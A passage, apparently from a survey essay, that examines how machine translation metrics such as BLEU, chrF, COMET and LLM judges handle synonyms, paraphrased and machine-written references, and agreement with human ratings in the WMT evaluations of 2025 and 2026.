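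Quinjica and colleagues take a negative number in the error columns to mean that the metric failed, scoring the wrong version at least as high as the original. This is doubtful because standard units normally measure distance from the metric's average drop, so a negative number may mean only that the score fell by less than average.

Suppose chrF falls by 2 points for each of nine wrong words and by 42 points for one translation that came out in modern Chinese instead of English. The average drop is 6 and the standard deviation is 12, so each wrong word gets (2 − 6)/12, or −0.33, even though chrF fell every time. The real chrF figures are similar, with +2.55 for translations into modern Chinese, which the test does include, and −0.36 for a wrong word. Reading a negative figure as a rise in the score is implausible for BLEU too, since changing "crow" to "pigeon" can raise BLEU only if it creates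 new matches with Legge's version.

The same effect can make a metric look better than it is. MetricX-24 failed to penalise output in modern Chinese, which got −1.27, and this low value raises the metric's other numbers. It is therefore safer to compare numbers within a row than within a column.

Within each row, the LLM judge separates wrong words from harmless changes very clearly, and MetricX-24 does so fairly well. COMET also separates them, because its numbers for harmless changes are even lower than its −0.17 for wrong words, which Quinjica and colleagues count as a failure. chrF hardly separates them. BLEU deducts more for a missing space in a name than for a wrong word, perhaps because names are among the few words that Legge's and GPT-4o mini's translations share.

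Wrong titles are harder for the metrics to score correctly. COMET deducts about as much for replacing "duke" with "king" as for adding Chinese characters after a name, and even the LLM judge deducts far less for a wrong title than for a wrong word. Titles such as "duke" and "king" appear in similar sentences, as do the names and months in the earlier tests.

Old texts are especially difficult for BLEU. As a preliminary check, Quinjica and colleagues compared each translation with a copy with its words in random order. BLEU scored the proper translation higher in only 57.8% of cases, whereas COMET, MetricX-24 and this LLM judge did so in over 99%. When Karpinska and colleagues ran a similar check on news and encyclopedia texts, BLEU got every pair right. Presumably Legge's English shares so few runs of words with GPT-4o mini's that many pairs tie. Replacing a right word with a wrong one can't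 lower the BLEU score if the right word wasn't adding to it.

The LLM judge's good result on wrong words fits the results *Hy-MT3* reports from WMT's 2026 evaluation, where evaluators based on language models clearly beat chrF and two COMET models on ordinary output. But Classical Chinese is very different from what most systems translate, and the harmless changes here aren't synonyms. A metric that doesn't penalize a missing space may still penalize a synonym such as "physician".

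### Synonyms that nobody checked

All of these tests assume that the changes meant to be harmless preserve the meaning. But a program that takes synonyms from WordNet will sometimes change "the old physician" to "the former physician", and a metric should lower the score for that.

Suppose a test labels 100 word replacements as harmless, but 20 of them change the meaning. A perfect metric would reject those 20, and the test would count them as wrongly penalised synonyms. The perfect metric would therefore have a 20% error rate, while a metric that accepted all 100 would have none. The test would rank the worse metric first, and adding more unchecked synonyms wouldn't fix that.

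Quinjica and colleagues give some idea of how often automatic changes go wrong. Two annotators who know Classical Chinese checked at least 100 changes of each kind. They rejected a pair if it didn't make the intended change or if it changed anything else.

| Intended change | Both accepted | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 93% | 2% |
| Wrong word | 86% | 5% |
| Modern meaning for an ancient one | 33% | 43% |
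| Sentences divided differently | 69% | 7% |
| Characters added | 64% | 8% |
| Name respaced | 56% | 31% |

In the remaining cases the annotators disagreed. Simple rules were enough to change a title, and those changes almost always worked. Replacing the ancient sense of a character with its modern sense was much harder, because GPT-4o mini had to find the word in the English translation that expressed the ancient sense. These figures show that a language model often fails to make a specific change when asked. They don't give an error rate for synonyms, because a pair could be rejected for reasons other than a supposedly harmless change altering the meaning.

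The final benchmark may still contain rejected pairs. Quinjica and colleagues write that they kept only pairs that clearly made the intended change, and they report 1,031 error pairs. But 1,031 is the sum of the 823 error pairs that both annotators accepted and the 208 that both rejected. The count of 334 harmless pairs is likewise the sum of 265 accepted and 69 rejected. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if it isn't, rejected pairs make up about a fifth of the benchmark.

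The faults would be concentrated in a few categories. For modern meanings, 83 of the 147 pairs would be ones that both annotators had rejected, so the finding that most metrics miss this error would mean very little. For respaced names, 49 of the 137 pairs would be rejected ones, which would weaken the result that BLEU deducts more for a missing space than for a wrong word. For wrong words, only 6 of the 102 pairs would be rejected ones.

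Karpinska and colleagues criticise a 2021 checklist by Sai and colleagues, which covered only Chinese-to-English translation, because nobody had verified its changes by hand and many altered more than one thing. For their own items with words that are too general, they had people make the changes, since someone had to be sure that a more precise translation existed. Amrhein and colleagues started with automatically chosen hints, such as "vegetable" and "penny" for the two senses of "stock". Some hints didn't point to one sense, so they checked them all and replaced the bad ones.

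People don't always agree about such changes either. In the Classical Chinese study, the two annotators both accepted 67% of all pairs, both rejected 17% and disagreed about the rest. But the work is fairly quick, because they judged only one small change at a time. Quinjica and colleagues found this more efficient than having them assess whole translations.

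## Experiments that rewrite or multiply the reference

Whether BLEU counts "doctor" as a match or a miss depends on whether the translator who wrote the reference chose "doctor" or "physician". The problem may therefore come less from the metric than from comparing every system with one person's wording. Researchers can test this by changing only the reference and keeping BLEU and the systems' output the same.

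### Billions of correct translations

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to write down every correct translation of a sentence. Their annotators listed equivalents for short phrases and then combined them. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano", an annotator might enter "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government", along with two ways of attaching the country, as in "the Italian premier" and "the premier of Italy". That gives eight translations of a four-word phrase, and each further phrase multiplies the number.

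They applied the method to 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. Each annotator needed two to two and a half hours per sentence. One annotator produced a median of 1.5 million English translations per Arabic sentence, and all annotators combined produced a median of 21 billion per Arabic sentence and 26 billion per Chinese sentence.

Even these lists were incomplete. Turning an independent human translation of the same sentence into the nearest listed one meant editing 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", a spelling variant or "this" for "that".

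Dreyer and Marcu also measured how much extra references help BLEU. They compared BLEU scores with HTER, which counts the edits a person makes to correct a machine translation. That person has no reason to change a harmless synonym, so HTER shouldn't penalize it. Their own metric, HyTER, counts the edits between the output and the nearest listed translation.

| Correlation with HTER | Arabic, one sentence | Chinese, one sentence | Arabic, 64 sentences | Chinese, 64 sentences |
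|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BLEU, four references | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HyTER, full lists | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Three extra references help BLEU a lot when it scores single sentences, and on Arabic they help as much as billions of listed translations. When it scores 64 sentences together, they make almost no difference, presumably because most of the unfair deductions cancel out. But the translations it scored came from only five systems from around 2010, and some were much better than others.

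### Paraphrases from a program

Extra human translations are expensive, so researchers looked for programs that could supply alternative wordings. In 2006, Owczarzak, Groves and colleagues extracted them from the test set in *Contextual Bitext-Derived Paraphrases in Automatic MT Evaluation*. If the French word *question* lines up with "question" in one reference, "issue" in another and "matter" in a third, their program treats the three English words as equivalent. It then makes copies of each reference with one word or phrase replaced. From 2,000 sentences, it found alternatives for 1,658 words and phrases.

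The extra references raised the BLEU score of a statistical system from 21.3 to 24.1 and that of a rule-based system from 17.8 to 20.4. But agreement with human judges on 100 sentences from the statistical system barely moved, from a correlation of 0.297 to 0.307. For the rule-based system, the correlations were too weak to mean anything. The judges gave the rule-based system the higher average, 4.0 to 3.8 out of 5, while BLEU put it lower both with and without the paraphrases. (The two systems translated different sentences, so this comparison is rough.)

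Some of the paraphrases were also wrong. One set grouped "matter" with "lot" and "case", and people who checked a small sample found that only 74% of the paraphrases kept the meaning. A system that used one of the wrong paraphrases would get credit for changing the meaning.

In *Paraphrasing for Automatic Evaluation*, published the same year, Kauchak and Barzilay search for a paraphrase of the reference that is closer to the wording of the machine translation being scored. They report that this made automatic evaluation more accurate. The method can only work if it avoids paraphrases that change the meaning, such as replacing "physician" with "lawyer" because the machine translation contains "lawyer".

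### Paraphrasing as much as possible

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected that the style of the reference matters more than the number of references. Human translators tend to follow the source's word order and choose the most obvious equivalent for each word, which produces what linguists call "translationese". A system that translates phrase by phrase will match such a reference more often than one that writes natural German, even if people prefer the natural German.

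The team took WMT's 2019 test set of 1,997 English news sentences and bought a second professional translation into German. Other linguists then paraphrased both translations. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrasers changed very little, so the team finally instructed them to change "as much as you can" while keeping the meaning, by using many synonyms, restructuring the sentence and starting it at a different point.

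One source sentence is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The ordinary translation keeps the headline's order. One paraphrase means "The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin fall silent", and another ends with the bells no longer ringing.

Freitag and colleagues then rescored all 22 systems from the 2019 evaluation and compared the rankings with WMT's human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so tau can be converted into an approximate number of pairs in the wrong order.

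| Reference for BLEU | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's translation | 0.72 | about 32 |
| Second professional translation | 0.76 | about 28 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's translation | 0.79 | about 24 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 0.77 | about 27 |
| Both professional translations | 0.75 | about 29 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 | about 24 |
| All four | 0.75 | about 29 |

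The best paraphrase corrected the ranking of about eight of the 231 pairs of systems. The gain is modest, but most pairs are easy to rank because some systems were much better than others. The gain is far larger among the seven systems that people rated highest.

| System | Human score | BLEU, WMT's translation | BLEU, paraphrase of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft (sd) | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
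| Microsoft (dl) | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

With WMT's translation as the reference, BLEU orders only 12 of the 21 pairs of systems correctly and puts Facebook's system, which people liked best, in sixth place. With the paraphrase as the reference, it orders 19 pairs correctly and ties on the other two, but only 1.8 points separate the first system from the last.

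Freitag and colleagues also improved BLEU's rankings by picking, for each sentence, whichever of the two professional translations had the higher adequacy rating. With this combined reference, BLEU orders 18 of the 21 pairs correctly, ties on one and gets two wrong. But raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for adequacy than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100 for WMT's reference), so adequacy doesn't explain why paraphrasing worked. The team suspects that a freely worded translation is harder to check against the source.

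### Why a rewritten reference ranks better

The matching word sequences suggest an explanation. In the output of Facebook's system, the four-token sequence that most often matched WMT's translation was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. Matches with the paraphrase were rarer and carried more meaning, for example "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("magnitude 7.5 earthquake"). A paraphraser can reword "he said" but must keep the magnitude. With a paraphrased reference, BLEU therefore depends more on names, numbers and terms, which have few alternatives that preserve the meaning.

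Paraphrasing the reference can correct a ranking, as systems A and B from the earlier example show. Per 100 words, A makes 2 harmful and 10 harmless substitutions, and B makes 6 harmful and 3 harmless ones. Suppose that 30 of the 100 words are names, numbers and terms, and that the harmful substitutions all fall on those 30 and the harmless ones on the other 70. Suppose also that a paraphraser rewrites the other 70 so thoroughly that neither system matches any of them. With the ordinary reference, A matches 88 words and B matches 91. With the paraphrased one, A matches 28 and B matches 24, so the better system scores higher.

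In the same example, if the paraphraser has changed "physician" to "medic", a system that wrongly writes "lawyer" scores no lower than one that correctly writes "physician", because neither word matches the reference. With a rewritten reference, systems no longer gain points for copying the translator's favorite words, but errors also go unpenalized wherever the paraphraser changed the word.

Freitag and colleagues tested the paraphrased reference on three more systems, two of which they had built to write more natural German. Raters gave the basic system 84.5, one with a program that rewrites the output to sound more natural 86.1, and one trained with back-translation (extra German text paired with a machine translation of it into English) 87.8. With WMT's reference, the BLEU scores in the same order were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which put the basic system first. With the paraphrase, they were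 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matches the raters' ranking.

Metrics that already credit related words also improved. Over the 22 systems, METEOR's tau rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and BERTScore's from 0.78 to 0.82. This suggests that the reference's sentence structure probably matters as well as its vocabulary. On the 2018 test set, BLEU's tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The results for both years cover only English to German.

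### Adding references and replacing them

In Freitag's experiment, all four references together did no better than the two professional translations alone. BLEU counts a match with any reference, so a system still gets full credit for matching the ordinary translation after a paraphrase is added. The paraphrases also matched little of the systems' output, and the ordinary references already matched most of that.

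In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that adding paraphrases to the references improved BLEU only slightly. They trained neural paraphrasers on about 20 million English sentences and added up to 20 paraphrases to each reference in seven of WMT's 2019 test sets. BLEU's correlation with human ratings of whole systems averaged 0.905 with the original references and 0.922 to 0.930 with paraphrases added, depending on the method. The best metric for each language pair averaged 0.985. Most of the gain came from the first paraphrase, and adding more than five brought no further improvement.

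The automatic paraphrases weren't always faithful. One reference reads "What provoked Lindsay Lohan to such very strange actions is currently completely unclear." The paraphraser with the most varied output turned it into "What prompted Lindsay Lohan's most extraordinary actions?", which omits that the answer is unclear.

Bawden and colleagues also had two native speakers write five paraphrases for each of 500 references, making them as different from one another as possible. On the same sentences, the correlation for whole systems was 0.895 with the original reference, 0.939 with the most varied automatic paraphrases and 0.948 with the human ones. For single sentences, the human paraphrases raised the correlation from 0.026 to 0.063, which is still close to zero.

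The human paraphrases corrected BLEU's choice between two translations in 8.30% of comparisons and made a correct choice wrong in 6.46%. In an invented example of how a good reference can do harm, the first reference is "The committee asked the old physician to resign last week", and the second is "Last week the elderly doctor was asked by the committee to step down".

| Translation | BLEU, first reference only | BLEU, both references |
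|---|---|---|
| The panel asked the old doctor to resign last week. (correct) | 39.3 | 40.5 |
| The elderly doctor asked the committee to resign last week. (wrong) | 35.5 | 50.2 |

With one reference, BLEU scores the correct translation higher. Adding the second reference gives the correct translation credit for "doctor", but it gives the wrong one much more credit, because the wrong one can now match "the elderly doctor" in one reference and "to resign last week" in the other.

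The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bawden and colleagues always kept the original reference, while Freitag's gains came from replacing it. Bawden's team also averaged over all systems, good and bad, and Freitag's gain was also modest when averaged that way. Neither group tested whether replacing the references would work as well for translation into English.

### Building systems towards a different target

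Developers also use BLEU to decide which version of a system to keep, so a bad reference can lead them to build a worse system. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) built two English-to-German systems from the same kinds of components. They made the design choices that raised BLEU on ordinary references for one system and on paraphrased references for the other. Professional linguists then compared the two systems on 1,000 sentences that had not been used to develop either one.

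| Result on the 2019 test set | Tuned to ordinary references | Tuned to paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating, 0 to 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Raters preferred it for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer who trusted ordinary BLEU would have rejected the better system because it scored five points lower. The two systems differed partly in whether they combined the predictions of four models. On the test sentences, combining them raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered the score against paraphrased references from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favors common, average wording.

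The system tuned to ordinary references translated "You have to tip your cap" word for word, as if it meant tilting a cap. The system tuned to paraphrases used the German idiom for raising one's hat. But its freer wording also led to an error. In "Thirty-two percent supported such a run", it translated "run" as *Ansturm*, which means a rush or an onslaught, when the literal *Lauf* was correct.

Some of the difference in quality may come from the tuning data. Half of the sentences used to tune the first system were originally German, while those used to tune the second were all originally English, like the test sentences.

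Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, kept the ordinary references and changed the metric that guides training. In their method, a system produces eight candidate translations, a formula scores each one against the reference, and training makes the high-scoring candidates more probable. They compared BLEU with a formula of their own, SIMILE:

SIMILE = (length penalty)^0.25 × cosine of the two sentence vectors

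Each sentence vector is the average of the vectors of its word pieces. The team trained the word-piece vectors on about 17 million paraphrase pairs, so that a sentence's vector would be closer to its paraphrase's vector than to those of other similar sentences. A synonym can therefore receive most of the credit that an exact match would. The length penalty lowers the score of candidates that are longer or shorter than the reference.

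The table gives each system's BLEU score followed by its average human rating, from 0 to 5, on 200 sentences.

| Training | Czech | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 / 0.98 | 27.5 / 0.93 | 17.9 / 1.22 | 14.5 / 0.98 |
| Rewarding BLEU | 17.4 / 0.90 | 27.9 / 0.85 | 18.0 / 1.21 | 15.1 / 1.03 |
| Rewarding SIMILE | 17.6 / 1.02 | 28.6 / 1.00 | 18.4 / 1.31 | 15.5 / 0.78 |

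Training with SIMILE as the reward raised BLEU more than training with BLEU as the reward. Human ratings also rose in three languages, although only the Russian gain over standard training was statistically significant. In Turkish, the SIMILE system had the highest BLEU score but clearly the lowest human rating, because it tended to repeat itself.

BLEU scores and human ratings mostly moved in the same direction here, but they moved in opposite directions in the experiment with paraphrased references. The systems in the two experiments differed greatly in quality. On Wieting's scale, a 1 means that the topic is right but the meaning is different, so most of these translations were bad. A system at that level can improve both overlap and adequacy by getting more names and numbers right. The German systems were already good, and much of the difference between them was in style. Wieting's raters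 also judged the translations against the reference instead of the source, which may have brought their ratings closer to BLEU.

In one example from Wieting and colleagues, the reference is "All that stuff sure does take a toll." The system trained on BLEU produced "None of this takes a toll", which means the opposite but got a BLEU score of 25.98. The system trained on SIMILE produced "All of this is certain to take its toll", which is accurate but got only 18.85. The negated sentence matches the reference's "a toll" and the full stop after it, while the accurate one has "its" instead of "a". Cosine similarity ranked the accurate sentence higher, at 77.20 against 54.52. The researchers chose examples by searching for sentences on which the two measures disagreed most, so this one doesn't show how often such errors happen.

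### References written by machines

Recent work has mostly tried to make references cheaper to produce. One way is to use machine output as a reference, an idea that goes back at least to *The Role of Pseudo References in MT Evaluation* (Albrecht and Hwa, 2008). According to Bawden and colleagues, this improved agreement with human judges, partly because the systems supplying the references were better than the ones being tested.

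That condition is hard to meet when the systems under test are the best available. Kanojia and colleagues nevertheless built pseudo-references for WMT's 2026 evaluation. Machine-written references also have their own style, so overlap metrics will presumably favor systems whose output resembles that of the models that generated the references, much as they favor translationese when a human translator writes the reference.

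References are still useful, even though many newer metrics can also use the source text. Lavie and colleagues put "References Still Help" in the title of their report on WMT's 2025 evaluation. The 2026 programme on Machine Translate also lists a paper on literary translation with multiple human and synthetic references.

### What a longer list of right answers can't do

More references can correct a ranking without showing which words are wrong. Suppose a set of references covers a certain share of the harmless substitutions that systems A and B make and none of the harmful ones. The table shows how many words per 100 still don't match.

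| Harmless substitutions covered | A's misses | B's misses | Share of A's misses that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 9.0 | 17% |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 29% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.6 | 50% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 80% |

A overtakes B once the references cover about 43% of the harmless substitutions. But even at 80% coverage, half of A's unmatched words are correct, and BLEU can't distinguish them from the errors. If the references contain "physician", "doctor" and "medic", neither the correct "medical practitioner" nor the wrong "lawyer" matches any of them.

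A reference set lists acceptable wordings, so unless the list is complete, a word's absence from it doesn't show that the word harms the translation. Dreyer and Marcu's lists had billions of entries, and a human translation from Chinese still differed from the nearest entry by about eight edits in a 24-word sentence. A metric that counted every such difference as an error would give a good human translation a low score.

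## How far scores agree with human ratings across many systems

Every year WMT has people rate the output of many translation systems, then checks which metrics rank the systems in the same order as the human ratings. Unlike experiments with altered translations, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a single word. But they use ordinary output, so harmful and harmless substitutions appear as often as they do in practice.

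### From 0.99 to "Stop Using BLEU"

When Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, they tested it on five sets of English translations from Chinese, three by commercial systems and two by people. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers who judged only how the text read, and at 0.96 with those of bilingual raters. But five sets are very few, and the human translations were easy to tell from the machine translations of 2002.

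In 2005, Banerjee and Lavie reported that their METEOR metric had a correlation of 0.964 with human scores for whole systems, against 0.817 for BLEU on the same data. For single sentences, METEOR's best correlation was 0.403. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit to the metric explains. METEOR therefore explained about 93% of the variation between those systems and at most about 16% of the variation between sentences.

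Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations from 34 papers. He concluded that this evidence supported using BLEU to help developers diagnose translation systems, but not to judge individual texts or test scientific hypotheses.

Two years later, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that many high correlations depended on a few systems that were far better or worse than the rest. Without these outliers, BLEU's correlation with human ratings often fell sharply. They also found that a small difference in BLEU often didn't correspond to a significant difference in human ratings.

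*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics with 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems. COMET agreed with the human ratings on which of two systems was better about 83% of the time, and BLEU about 75%. WMT's 2022 evaluation found neural metrics more accurate and more robust than BLEU, so its report had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. In WMT's 2024 evaluation, BLEU was still near the bottom of the ranking, with an average score of 0.589 against 0.688 for COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET.

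### The 2025 results

The next evaluation didn't fit this pattern. The table shows the averages Lavie and colleagues report over 14 language pairs. Its middle column leaves out translation systems that developers had probably tuned to a metric.

| Metric | System level | System level, without tuned systems | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
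| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.551 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracies. For each pair of systems, a statistical test turns the human ratings into a degree of confidence that A is better than B, and another test does the same with the metric's scores. The pair then contributes

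1 − |human confidence − metric confidence|

to the average. If the human ratings give 0.98 and BLEU gives 0.60, the pair contributes 0.62. If BLEU gives 0.10, the pair contributes only 0.12.

At segment level, agreement is the percentage of pairs of translations of the same source that the metric and the human rater rank the same way, including pairs that are tied in both sets of scores. WMT sets a threshold for each metric and counts any smaller difference in that metric's scores as a tie.

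The two sentinels are models deliberately given too little information. One receives only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Its system-level score of 0.509 is roughly what a metric gets with no information about the translations. At segment level it is correct only when raters scored both translations in a pair equally, so its 0.193 means that about a fifth of the pairs were ties. The other sentinel receives only the translation, so it can't check whether the translation matches the source. It still scored 0.494 at segment level, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 and not much lower than BLEU.

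YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led at segment level. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore, comparing word vectors and giving rare words more weight. METEOR was not a baseline in 2025 and is not planned as one for 2026, so the large recent campaigns provide no direct evidence about it.

BERTScore and YiSi-1 give credit for related words, and BLEU doesn't. In this test, BERTScore matched BLEU's agreement with human ratings at system level and was only 0.010 ahead at segment level. YiSi-1 was ahead of BLEU by 0.021 at system level and 0.015 at segment level. Both should have been well ahead if wrongly penalised synonyms were BLEU's main problem here. Perhaps BLEU's deductions for synonyms mostly cancelled out, or perhaps BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare words using vectors, gave credit for wrong words along with right ones, but these averages can't show which.

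### Why the trained metrics fell behind

Tuning is the best-supported explanation. A developer can have a system produce many candidate translations and keep the one with the highest COMET score, or use COMET as the reward in training. Both methods favor translations that COMET scores highly, including those with errors it doesn't detect. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranked that year's systems with automatic metrics before the human ratings arrived, warned that its ranking might favor systems that use metric scores to choose among candidates.

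Kanojia and colleagues used reference-free metrics to select candidates for their pseudo-references, and some of the selected documents were in the wrong language. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 documents, though nine of those were mistakes because the program confused Indonesian with Malay. Most of the correctly flagged documents were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

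When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that were probably tuned to a metric, agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.711 to 0.756 for MetricX-25. BLEU's agreement barely changed, presumably because few developers still tune their systems to it. If more did, its agreement would probably fall too.

Without the tuned systems, COMET-22 and BLEU are level, at 0.770 and 0.769. Tuning therefore explains why COMET-22 fell behind BLEU, but it doesn't explain why COMET-22 lost the clear lead it had the year before. Lavie and colleagues name several other possible causes and say the result needs more analysis.

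Segments in the WMT task were single sentences up to 2024 and have since been longer passages, according to the 2026 task description (WMT26, 2026). Longer segments should help overlap metrics because chance differences in wording even out. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of being a harmless substitution. In a 20-word sentence, the share of such words typically varies by 6.7 percentage points around the average, but in a 100-word paragraph it varies by only 3. A good sentence is therefore more likely than a good paragraph to lose many points by chance.

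Long segments may also hurt COMET-22, which compresses each text into one vector and was trained on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019, mostly of single sentences. But splitting passages into sentences didn't help another trained metric. SEGALE-QE, an extension of MetricX that scores each sentence and averages the results, reached 0.654 at system level and 0.509 at segment level. The reference-free MetricX-25, which scored whole passages, reached 0.681 and 0.524.

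WMT also chose its source texts with a program that predicts how hard a text is to translate, and it covered more languages than before, including Bhojpuri and Maasai. Trained metrics have few human ratings to learn from in such languages. Translation quality varied more in these languages, and some systems produced output in the wrong language, dialect or script. Any metric can rank systems more easily when their quality differs widely, so this variation may have raised BLEU's agreement with human ratings.

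Longer passages also meant fewer segments per language pair, which makes every figure less certain. The choice of measure made almost no difference. The soft measure averages BLEU's segment scores, although BLEU should pool its counts over the whole test set. Plain pairwise accuracy doesn't need this averaging, and it gives BLEU 0.767, compared with 0.770 under the soft measure.

The choice of segments could matter more for the question of synonyms. To avoid paying raters for near-identical translations, WMT had them rate only the half of the source texts that the systems translated most differently, as measured by chrF between the systems' outputs. If ten systems translated a sentence in the same words, except that one wrote "dentist" instead of "doctor", their outputs would share nearly all their characters, and WMT would probably have dropped the sentence. The test therefore seems to have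 left out many cases where one wrong word decides which translation is better. Lavie and colleagues describe this selection but don't offer it as a reason for chrF's good result.

### Why LLM judges were better on systems than on segments

GPT-4.1 came first at system level, but BLEU beat it at segment level, possibly in part because of ties. LLM judges tend to give round scores, so they often rate two translations equally when a human rater slightly prefers one. Llama 4 Maverick is an extreme case. Its 0.730 at system level shows that its scores contained information, but its 0.176 at segment level was below the result for the sentinel that ties every pair, so it must have given equal scores very often. Over hundreds of segments, the few remaining differences can still show which system is better.

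A reference translation also helped TASER, a judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3. With the reference, its score rose from 0.833 to 0.846 at system level and from 0.499 to 0.549 at segment level. This put it slightly ahead of BLEU on segments and far ahead on systems.

Reference quality mattered most for metrics that depend on references. In five of the language pairs that Lavie and colleagues compared, raters ranked the human reference above every system, but in three others it ranked somewhere in the middle. BLEU's system-level accuracy was 0.151 lower in those three pairs, and the accuracy of chrF, spBLEU, BERTScore and YiSi-1 fell by similar amounts. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 0.030, and several smaller LLM judges were more accurate on the three pairs than on the five, so the three don't seem to have been harder for every kind of metric.

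### The 2026 results

*Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's 2026 evaluation for eight translation directions. They include spBLEU but not BLEU itself.

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly (judge using Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
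| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |

These numbers cannot be compared with those from 2025. chrF's formula has not changed, so its rise from 0.789 to 0.890 at system level must come from the data or the way WMT measured agreement. The 2026 results cover fewer directions, different systems and a different kind of reference, and the raters saw three translations side by side. The segment-level measure is also new. It correlates the differences between translations' metric scores with the differences between their human scores, so it rises when a metric and a rater both score the same two translations far apart. The 2025 measure counted each pair as right or wrong, regardless of the size of the difference.

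In the table, the best LLM judges now agree most closely with human ratings at both system and segment level. At system level, spBLEU falls 0.115 short of perfect agreement, about 50% more than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which falls 0.076 short. The gap between them is much wider at segment level. However, the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B did no better than spBLEU at system level and worse at segment level.

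BERTScore again did no better than exact matching, trailing spBLEU at both levels even though it can credit "doctor" for "physician" and spBLEU can't. The two metrics differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting related words. But it does show that comparing word vectors instead of requiring exact matches doesn't guarantee better agreement with people.

Kanojia and colleagues ranked the 2026 systems by chrF against their own pseudo-references. Over all 16 language pairs, Kendall's tau with the human ranking of 38 systems was 0.63. Ignoring ties, that means about 130 of the 703 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. On segments that also had a translation a person wrote from scratch, they ranked 30 systems against each kind of reference. Tau was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations, so fewer than 40 of the 435 pairs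 of systems were in the wrong order in each case.

The tau across all systems was 0.83, but chrF still ranked one of the most prominent far too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score, 64.0, while human raters placed it eighth. It had written 23% of the pseudo-references, so its score probably benefited from matches with its own usual wording. An advantage like this keeps the deductions for synonyms from cancelling out when systems are compared.

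### How large a difference in BLEU has to be

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a difference between two systems' scores must be before human ratings are likely to support it. When one system leads by 3.0 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that human ratings will also favor it by a statistically significant margin. The corresponding gap is 2.8 points for chrF and 0.017 for COMET-22, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

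A much smaller gap is enough for the difference in BLEU scores to be statistically significant. When two systems differ by 0.87 points, a test on the BLEU scores alone has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. So if two systems differ by 1.5 points, a developer can often be confident that one has more overlap with the reference, but not that people would notice a difference in quality.

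Harmless synonyms can account for a 3-point BLEU gap. In the invented comparison of systems A and B, three more mismatched words per 100 lowered BLEU by about 6.4 points. At that rate, one or two more synonyms per 100 words would be enough. The 80% figure is an average over the systems that took part in 2025, and it may be too high for two systems with very different styles.

### What agreement with overall quality says about adequacy

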